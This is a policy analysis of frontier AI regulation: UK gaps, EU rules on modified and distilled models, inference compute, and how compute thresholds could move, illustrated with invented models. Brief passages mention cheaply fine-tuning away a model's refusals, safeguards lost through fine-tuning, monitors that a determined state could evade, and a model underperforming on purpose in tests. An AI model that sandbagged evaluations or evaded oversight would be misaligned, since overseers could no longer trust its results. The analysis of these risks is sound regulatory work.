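The gaps are still large. Helix, the fictional toxin-design model, could help someone make a weapon without being connected to a hospital or power station. A company that uses a model only for its own research supplies it to nobody, so the main model in the Hugging Face attack would probably not have been covered. Open-weight models are a harder problem than Smith's account suggests. A developer in China may not know that a British energy company has downloaded its model, and it has little reason to comply with a demand from ministers.

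Narayan had presented the changes to the bill, and plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents, as first steps. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports to the prime minister, leads the wider work. None of this is the law that Labour promised in 2024, because the changes apply only when a British service depends on a model, so a company can build the world's most powerful model without being covered.

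### The Commons committee's ten gaps

On 13 October MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. They then heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would judge the new protections in the cyber bill against this evidence.

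Its first report came five weeks later. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the MPs praise AISI but stress that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, they write, doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They list ten gaps in British law. Other jurisdictions have at least partly addressed most of them:

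| Gap the committee found in Britain | A comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | California defines catastrophic risk, but companies decide how much of it to accept |
| No statutory power to get access to models | The European Commission can demand access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor |
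| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | California requires summaries of the risks from internal use |
| No required evidence of safety before release | The EU's voluntary code asks for a risk report, normally by release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The EU, California, New York and Illinois require it |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
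| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The EU's strictest tier includes open-weight models |
| Inadequate liability and redress | EU product liability rules that cover software are due to apply from 9 December 2026 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects safety staff at frontier developers |

The first gap concerns risk thresholds, which define how much danger is too much, for example what chance of helping a terrorist build a weapon would make a model unacceptable. These differ from the compute thresholds that have divided American and European legislators, which determine who has duties. At present Giant's developer sets the risk threshold itself, even in the EU and California. The committee wants the government to set it, with advice from scientists and accountability to Parliament.

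That is a large and difficult change. With an agreed limit, a regulator could tell a company that its own assessment showed too much risk. But without better ways to measure danger, a numerical limit could give a false impression of rigour. A country would still need a trigger to decide which developers must show they are below the limit, and the report's summary gives no compute or revenue figure for this.

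The committee thinks five approaches may be necessary together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It wants the government to publish a strategy that explains how old and new laws would fit together, because each approach has limits on its own. Criminal law, for example, already covers some AI tools for making abusive images, but it does little about accidents.

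The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of the five for a tiered system, since it could produce tiers without a fixed line between them. Britain has regulated workplaces this way since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Every employer must protect its staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the cost and effort of reducing it. The duty therefore requires far more of a chemical plant than of a bookshop. On the same principle, Retouch would filter its pictures, Student's developer would watch for hacking, and Giant's developer would test each new model for catastrophic risks before releasing it. The duty would also keep up with technology. But it is vague, so a small developer may not know what is enough until an inspector or a court decides, and a court case after a catastrophe doesn't help the victims. British workplace law deals with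 this partly through detailed codes and an experienced inspectorate, neither of which exists yet for AI.

The MPs think all this would be good for the economy. They quote estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output over the next decade, and argue that people won't adopt it widely unless they trust it. They also hope to sell British expertise in testing to other countries. The argument about trust is plausible, although people have adopted chatbots very quickly without the law the committee wants.

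### Would a law cost Britain its access?

The dispute reached a critical point within three weeks. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read MPs part of a letter from AISI. In it, AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) by Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee. Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then said that testing before release should become the norm.

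Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier law, telling the BBC on 6 December that Britain could pass one and as a result have "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release, thought no country could pass such a law on its own, and said that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having players with no rules. Officials have a related fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds defended the existing reliance on regulators in each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). This was in substance the policy of the 2023 White Paper.

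Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It clearly has the legal power to do so. Foreign carmakers must meet British safety standards, and the EU applies its AI Act to any company that puts a model on its market. It is unclear whether AI companies would accept Britain's terms or leave.

Some evidence supports Reynolds. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers after the government demanded access to encrypted data. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain also has less bargaining power than the places that have passed frontier laws. The EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 70 million, and the companies have their headquarters in California.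 The committee accepts that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

But Britain has no frontier law, so something else must have caused the delays behind its 7%. The EU has many other technology laws, so its AI Act is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two figures. Even if it did, a similar British law would affect about four more releases in every hundred, and some of those would only be late. However, the figures count all releases equally, and losing one model that finds software flaws could matter more than losing ten chatbots. Apple was resisting a demand that would have weakened its product for every customer who relied on it, which is a much heavier burden than filing a safety report.

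Avoiding a law also doesn't guarantee access. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models by an order unrelated to British regulation, and Britain had no frontier law during Narayan's weeks of negotiation. The idea that Britain has nobody to regulate also has one large exception, Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London.

The government's amendment is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. It would create powers to inspect foreign AI developers and make them test their models, if essential services depend on them. If a British legal duty would drive the companies away, these powers might too. Ministers who believe that companies will tolerate the powers need a better reason to reject a duty to report serious incidents.

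Reynolds's argument is strongest against compulsory testing before release. If a British test took a month, a company might launch everywhere else first, and British hospitals and banks would have to wait for tools that attackers abroad could already use. The argument is weak against duties that companies already perform elsewhere. Giant's developer has to publish a safety framework in California and report serious incidents in the EU, so sending copies to London would cost it almost nothing, and it would be very unlikely to abandon a market of 70 million people to avoid doing so. A law limited to such duties, with protection for whistleblowers and a right for AISI to ask questions after an incident, would close several of the gaps the committee identified with little risk to Britain's access to new models, but it wouldn't let Britain stop a dangerous one.

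Ministers would prefer an international agreement, which would remove the danger that companies favour another country. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the committee has begun collecting evidence for a global convention that year. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, agrees that Britain could lead the effort but warns that the effort needs both the United States and China to take part. If either refuses, Parliament will face the same choice about a British law a year later, with more capable models in use.

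## What happens when a model is modified, distilled or given more computation?

Frontier laws mostly classify a model by how its developer trained it, but models keep changing afterwards. For example, the developer of Cedar, an invented open-weight model with 500 billion parameters, used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it on 10 trillion tokens. The EU presumes that Cedar is a systemic-risk model because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, while the American state laws don't cover it because their threshold is 10^26 FLOP. After each change to Cedar, somebody has to work out which tier the result belongs to and who is responsible for it.

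### Changes by the original developer

Developers constantly distil their models, merge versions, and store weights less precisely so that a model runs on cheaper chips (quantisation), which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Updates by Cedar's own developer are the easiest case, because the European Commission counts them all as the same model. Every version the developer makes, including a small one for phones, therefore stays in the upper tier.

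California's SB 53 adds compute from later fine-tuning to a model's original training compute, so Cedar would become a frontier model if its developer used another 7 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune it. That is more than twice what Cedar took to train, but a model that finished pre-training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would need only another 10^25. Leading models now commonly get that much further training, so a developer could enter California's frontier tier months after releasing a model.

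### The one-third rule

Responsibility can shift when a different company modifies Cedar. The AI Act doesn't specify when this makes the company a provider, so the Commission's guidelines supply a test. The modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As a rough measure, the change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Cedar is 10^25 FLOP. Each training token takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP (six operations for each of 500 billion parameters), so a company would have to train Cedar on about 3.3 trillion more tokens to exceed that threshold.

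Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when it isn't. A company that can't find out or estimate Cedar's training compute therefore has a threshold a third as high as that of a company that knows it.

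| Another company's change to Cedar | Compute | Share of the original | Provider if Cedar's compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes its refusals with 10 million tokens | 3 × 10^19 | 0.0001% | No | No |
| Teaches it contract law with 1 billion tokens | 3 × 10^21 | 0.01% | No | No |
| Adds languages with 1.5 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 | 15% | No | Yes |
| Retrains it broadly with 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

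The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. In effect, a change crosses the threshold if the new training data amounts to more than a third of the old. That indicates reasonably well how much documentation has gone out of date, but it is a poor guide to danger. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler gave, the computing for the first change costs about $20.

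The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that removing the refusals was a significant change in systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the guidelines specify little on this point. Such a decision would be awkward to apply, because a hobbyist with a $20 budget would owe the same safety duties as Cedar's developer.

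A better reading leaves Cedar's developer responsible for small changes. The Commission holds those who make large changes responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. That implies the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Evaluators also have to match the skills of the people likely to misuse it. Cedar's developer should therefore find out what Cedar can do without its refusals before publishing the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards. This duty seems to belong to the developer, since it can afford the tests and is the only one able to withhold the weights.

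If a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one is too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. The guidelines don't limit those duties to the modification. For now the Commission expects the rule to affect few companies and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

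### Do small modifications add up?

Suppose four companies modify Cedar in turn, each starting from the previous company's version and using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Together they use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of Cedar's original compute, but each uses only 10%, well below the threshold of a third. The guidelines don't say whether to add the modifications together. If each company measures its own modification against the version it received, the threshold rises from 10^25 FLOP for the first company to 1.3 × 10^25 for the fourth. No company then becomes a provider, though the final model may differ greatly from the one that Cedar's developer assessed.

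If a single company made all four changes, the Commission would probably add them up, since otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by working in stages. The rule is harder to apply when four separate companies each make one change. Regulators could measure the total change since the last version with a responsible provider, but then the fourth company would take on all the duties after making a quarter of the changes, and it would need records from the three unrelated companies before it.

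Another gap lies just below the upper tier. Under the Commission's counting rules, the total compute for a model built from existing weights includes the compute used to produce those weights. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. But the company has added only 31% of the original compute, so by the rough measure it isn't a provider, and the original provider didn't make the change. This can happen only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could close the gap by treating any modification that pushes a model over the threshold as significant.

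Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no computing, but if each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and enters the upper tier.

California's running total of training compute would cover gradual growth better if it carried over when a model moved from one company to another. Suppose a start-up adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's model, which was trained with 9.8 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, but a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, and a court would have to decide whether supplying the last 3% of the compute counts as training one. Even if the court decided that it did, the start-up would have only the lower tier's duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

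### When a new model learns from an old one

These rules depend on a derived model using the original's weights, but a distilled student copies its teacher's behaviour without using the teacher's weights. The one-third rule doesn't apply because nobody has modified the teacher. The student is a new model, and whoever trains it is its provider.

The EU's count includes the compute used to generate a student's private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a rival uses Cedar to generate 1 trillion tokens, at about 10^12 FLOP each, and trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens, including those. Generating the data takes 10^24 FLOP and training takes 1.5 × 10^24, so the student's total is 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the EU's threshold. If the rival had started from Cedar's weights instead, all of Cedar's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted.

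Counting the teacher's training would put every student of Giant, the invented frontier model from earlier sections, in the upper tier, however weak the student was. But leaving it out means, strangely, that the duties for this small model depend on who makes it. If Cedar's developer makes it, the Commission regards it as a version of Cedar, with all the upper tier's safety duties. If the rival makes an identical one, it falls in the lower tier, and the rival doesn't have to test it for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates it.

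New York's legislators tried to cover distillation directly. The original RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million, or one made from such a model by "knowledge distillation". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the distillation clause applied only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The act's duties also applied only to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

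The clause would have applied mainly to big companies, such as a rich rival that distilled Giant, or Giant's own developer when it released a cheaper version. It would have placed no duties on the developer of Student, the invented model distilled from Giant. Student's final training run cost about $4 million, or nearly $10 million if the computing for its artificial data counts, so it might have met the $5 million condition, but its developer had spent far less than $100 million.

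The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they also removed the $100 million condition for frontier models, which brought the definition into line with California's. Hochul objected to the original act in general terms, saying that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The distillation clause therefore seems to have been removed because California had no equivalent, not because anyone had found distilled models harmless. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects the change to make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Giant's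 developer still has to publish a safety framework because of Giant, but it may not owe a separate report on a distilled version.

Congress is treating distillation as theft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which targets the unauthorised extraction of a model's abilities. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle and warns that distilled models may keep a frontier system's abilities while losing its safeguards. It also argues that the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies on breaches of a company's terms of service. However it is worded, a theft law covers only distillation done without permission. If Giant's developer licensed the distillation, the bill would not apply, even though Student would be just as good at hacking.

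### More computation and tools after training

Cedar can also become more capable without any further training. One way is to let it reason for longer before it answers. Another is to let it try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If Cedar completes a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller. Someone must also be able to recognise the right answer, which is easy for some dangerous tasks. For instance, a program can check whether a software flaw is real.

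If each of the 50 attempts takes 10,000 tokens, together they use about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a sixty-millionth of Cedar's training compute, which stays at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training compute also stays the same if a company gives Cedar a web browser, a memory and a place to run code so that it can work through a long task as an agent. By the Commission's rough measure, the company has not modified Cedar, but it may become the provider of an AI system, with duties that depend on the system's use.

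*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference compute. The trade-off varies by task, since extra attempts help little when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. But the example illustrates why training compute is only a partial measure of what a model can do, even when the developer counts it honestly.

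Adding inference compute to the total wouldn't fix this, because that would mostly measure popularity. If Cedar answered a billion questions a day with 500 tokens each, it would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and match its training compute in two months, without becoming any more capable. The relevant quantity is how much computation the model can spend on one task. A regulator can account for that only by testing the model with a stated compute budget and stated tools, and repeating the tests when either increases.

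*Beyond Training* says the EU's threshold doesn't address inference. That is correct for how models enter the upper tier, but inference matters a good deal once they are in it. Under the Code, signatories should consider the computing resources and software a model is likely to have in use, and adjust both when they test it. They also have to update their risk report if extra tools or inference compute materially change what the model can do, and finish the update before releasing a change they make themselves. Cedar's developer therefore has to keep up with these gains. The developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to unless the Commission designates the model, even if long reasoning makes that model better than Cedar at finding software flaws.

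Regulators could also monitor models while they run. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to do this, verify claims about models or enforce limits on them, and finds that major companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen. It rates none of the twenty as adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade them. Fine-tuning also removes safeguards built into the model, although a hosting company's own checks can survive it. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement and draw on evidence from commercial providers, so they offer little reassurance that these methods would work on a copy of Cedar on a private machine.

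### Models no riskier than one already assessed

A developer that releases a new version every month can't give each one a full safety assessment. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, so evaluating twelve versions one after another would take at least 240 working days, nearly a full working year. Samwald and colleagues therefore lighten the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when a signatory compares it with a "safe reference model".

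To serve as the reference, a model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its report. (A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify.) The company has to know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for its own models, and must have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new version then has to meet three conditions for each risk on which the company wants relief:

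- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new version could cause the harm.
- The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight tests, apart from increases too small to matter.
- The company knows of no difference, for example in design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The company then doesn't have to use outside evaluators, give independent researchers free access to the new version or publish a summary of its risk report. If the version qualifies on every risk, the company can also stop the six-monthly updates. It still has to identify risks, run the lightweight tests, justify the comparison to the AI Office and report serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a new danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete everything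 it skipped.

The talk *The EU Code of Practice* uses Anthropic's model family to explain the purpose. A company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and rely on that work for the smaller ones if it applies similar safeguards. *Safety and Security Framework*, an early template for company frameworks from the evaluation organisation METR, had a heading for "safely derived models". The Code's final test is better because descent from a safe model is very weak evidence of safety. A quantised Cedar that scores slightly lower and keeps its safeguards would qualify. Cedar without its refusals would fail the third condition, even though it would get the same scores on most tests.

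Reassessing every version would catch some dangers that lightweight tests miss, such as a model that performs badly on purpose. It would also take up scarce evaluators' time with near-copies, and might discourage a company from releasing a version that only fixed a fault. The relief seems the better choice, mainly because it uses a fixed reference, which the one-third rule lacks, and that reference must be a model with a full assessment of its own. If a company released ten versions, each slightly more capable than the last, it would have to compare the tenth with that reference and not with the ninth.

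The exception for older models is weaker because it doesn't require anyone to have fully assessed the reference model. It matters less each year, since a new version qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than a model from before July 2025. A bigger limitation is that the company chooses the tests and makes the comparison itself, and the AI Office can check only the versions it has time for. The comparison also covers only the provider's own versions, so another company that fine-tunes Cedar with compute below the one-third threshold normally doesn't have to run even the lightweight tests.

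## How can the line between tiers move as AI improves?

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because more models cross it each year as developers spend more on training, and the models below it become more capable as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. OpenAI released it nine months before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If training efficiency triples each year, another developer could have matched GPT-4 using less compute than the threshold after about eight months, so the threshold could already have missed such a model when the negotiators agreed on it.

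A higher compute threshold misses more of the dangerous models and a lower one covers more of the ordinary ones, so no single number fixes both problems. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, from spring 2025, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that many models were probably already above 10^25 FLOP and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

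### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two of these have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the 10^25 threshold, but Epoch can't rule out that they exceed it.

These counts are uncertain because Epoch often infers compute from test scores when developers don't disclose it. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, yet by May 2026 Epoch placed it among the three models above 10^26. The Commission should have better figures from the notifications it receives,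 but it hasn't published them.

The most detailed forecast is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning. They project the world's total AI compute, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year in their median case. They then assume that 40% of it goes into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide this between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

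| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 | Total above 10^27 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

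The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. In the median forecast, about 22 new models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier hardly changes. That stability is partly a result of the forecast's assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did before. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, their ranges contained every observed count, but the medians were sometimes far off. In 2021, for example, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest, against a median estimate of 9.

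These numbers also differ from the number of models under EU supervision. The forecast includes some models that never reach the European market and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, but it leaves out modified versions that might need separate supervision.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61, if investment levels off and the largest computing cluster costs $30 billion, to 528, if one cluster costs about $1 trillion. Epoch concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

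Both forecasts imply far more models than the three Epoch had identified by May 2026, though developers' secrecy probably explains some of the difference.

The number of models covered matters because regulators have to read the reports on them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. If the unit doesn't grow, the median forecast implies about two models per person at the end of 2026 and nearly five by the end of 2028. The workload is smaller than these ratios suggest because one company's models share much of their paperwork.

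### Five ways to move the line

The EU's main tool is a delegated act, a legal measure that the Commission adopts under powers given by the AI Act. Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model now takes less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The Commission decides which matters more and has no deadline for changing the threshold.

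California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but any change still needs a new law. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds by rule, without new legislation.

A line defined relative to other models moves as AI improves, without anyone having to revise it. The EU's capability test, in Article 3(64), already compares models with the most advanced ones. A compute threshold can also be relative. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. In an example from Kumar and Manning, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months, and the rules then cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute.

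But under such a rule, a developer's tier depends on what its rivals train. Giant, the invented model from earlier sections, took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If it were the world's largest model, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If its developer then trained a model with ten times the compute, the threshold would rise to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a new model that used as much compute as Comet's, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would no longer be covered. The regulator also has to know about the largest training run, which may be secret or in another country.

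Maldonado proposes a capability-based definition that CAISI would write and keep current. It would track danger more directly than the other four methods, but developers would learn their tier late, as with any test.

Regulators can also leave the line where it is and make exceptions for individual models, applying the strict duties to some below it and exempting some above it. This works for a few models but would take a great deal of time for a hundred.

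| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Months once the Commission acts, but it may not act | Good between changes | High, because the argument is about one number |
| California's annual review | Slow, because a new law must follow | Good | High, first at the department and then in the legislature |
| Relative line | Fast | Poor near the line | Low once the formula is law |
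| Agency's capability definition | Fairly fast if the agency has enough experts | Poor before training | Considerable, because companies help to write the tests |
| Case-by-case decisions | Fast for one model, slow for many | Poor | High, and mostly out of public view |

A relative line seems the best of these options for the upper tier. To make it more predictable, the regulator could publish the new threshold every January and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards, so developers would know the threshold before paying for the compute. The regulator would still need the power to designate efficient models as upper-tier when they fall below the line.

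### The dispute over 10^25

France began pressing for a change before the duties for general-purpose models applied. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that a French government paper of 20 January 2025 asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk by 2 August. French officials had a Paris developer, Mistral, to consider. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so raising the threshold tenfold would have taken the model out of the upper tier.

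Industry groups joined in that spring. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, complained that a rigid compute threshold created legal uncertainty. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025), from the German digital industry association, asked for regular revisions and, in the long term, a capability test. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before August and an optional capability test as an alternative to compute. An optional test would let each company choose whichever measure kept it out of the upper tier.

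The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, also wanted changes. In a statement issued when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the upper tier. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way for providers to contest their classification, explore measures other than compute, and say that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, they had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

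Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold, and that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify digital law, which became the Digital Omnibus, but Germany raised it there that autumn. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes a ten-page wish list in which the German government asked for criteria beyond computing power.

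The Omnibus did not change the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up. As of early December 2026, the Commission has published no delegated act, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

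The Commission was right not to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The experts' statement named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Epoch estimated that training Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but couldn't estimate the figure for the other two. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore have missed some of the models the upper tier was meant for. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that 10^25 covered all the frontier models of the time.

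A relative line would have been a sensible middle course. A line at a tenth of Grok 3's compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models for which Epoch gave a figure were above that. Mistral Large 2 would have left the upper tier, and Claude Opus 4 would have stayed.

The case for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is stronger now. The median forecast expects a model to pass 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, and if one has, a tenth of the largest model's training compute is at least 10^26. The Commission can check this from the notifications it receives. But a higher threshold makes designation more important, because more capable models would fall below it. It therefore seems wrong to review the threshold before the criteria for designation.

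### Which models would leave the upper tier?

Suppose developers release five closed models over four years. Ash, Birch, Elm and Yew are each the largest model at the time of their release. Hazel comes out a year after Birch and matches its abilities with about a third of the compute. The table compares a fixed line of 10^25 FLOP, a line that rises to 10^26 FLOP in year two, and a relative line at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Each line applies every year to all models still on sale.

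| Model | Release | Training compute | Fixed line | Line raised in year two | Relative line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Year 1 | 4 × 10^25 | Stays in | Leaves in year 2 | Leaves in year 3 |
| Birch | Year 2 | 2 × 10^26 | Stays in | Stays in | Leaves in year 4 |
| Elm | Year 3 | 9 × 10^26 | Stays in | Stays in | Stays in |
| Hazel | Year 3 | 7 × 10^25 | Stays in | Never enters | Never enters |
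| Yew | Year 4 | 4 × 10^27 | Stays in | Stays in | Stays in |
| Models in the upper tier in year 4 | | | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The relative line rises from 4 × 10^24 FLOP in year one to 2 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and finally 4 × 10^26. This keeps the upper tier small, but in year three the line covers Birch and misses Hazel, though both can do the same things. A line could also apply only once, when a model is released, as in Kumar and Manning's example. Ash and Birch would then never leave the upper tier, which would grow each year by the number of models that qualified.

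### Should an old model's duties end?

Suppose tests in year one found that Ash could guide a novice through an attack on a small water company if the user got past its refusals. Ash is just as capable in year three, when it leaves the tier under the relative line. If it left the EU's upper tier, its developer could stop monitoring for misuse and reporting serious incidents. The developer could also publish Ash's weights without first assessing what people might do with them.

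The EU AI Act's definitions support letting the duties end. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, so a danger can stop being "systemic" just because many models share it. A second, practical argument is that Ash adds little danger once Birch and Elm can do the same things better, and that defenders have had two years to prepare.

This argument is convincing if anyone can already download a model as dangerous as Ash. It is much weaker if Birch and Elm are still well guarded, because attackers would then turn to Ash, the one model whose developer had dropped its safeguards. If every developer could use the others' models to justify relaxing its own safeguards, soon none of the models would be well guarded.

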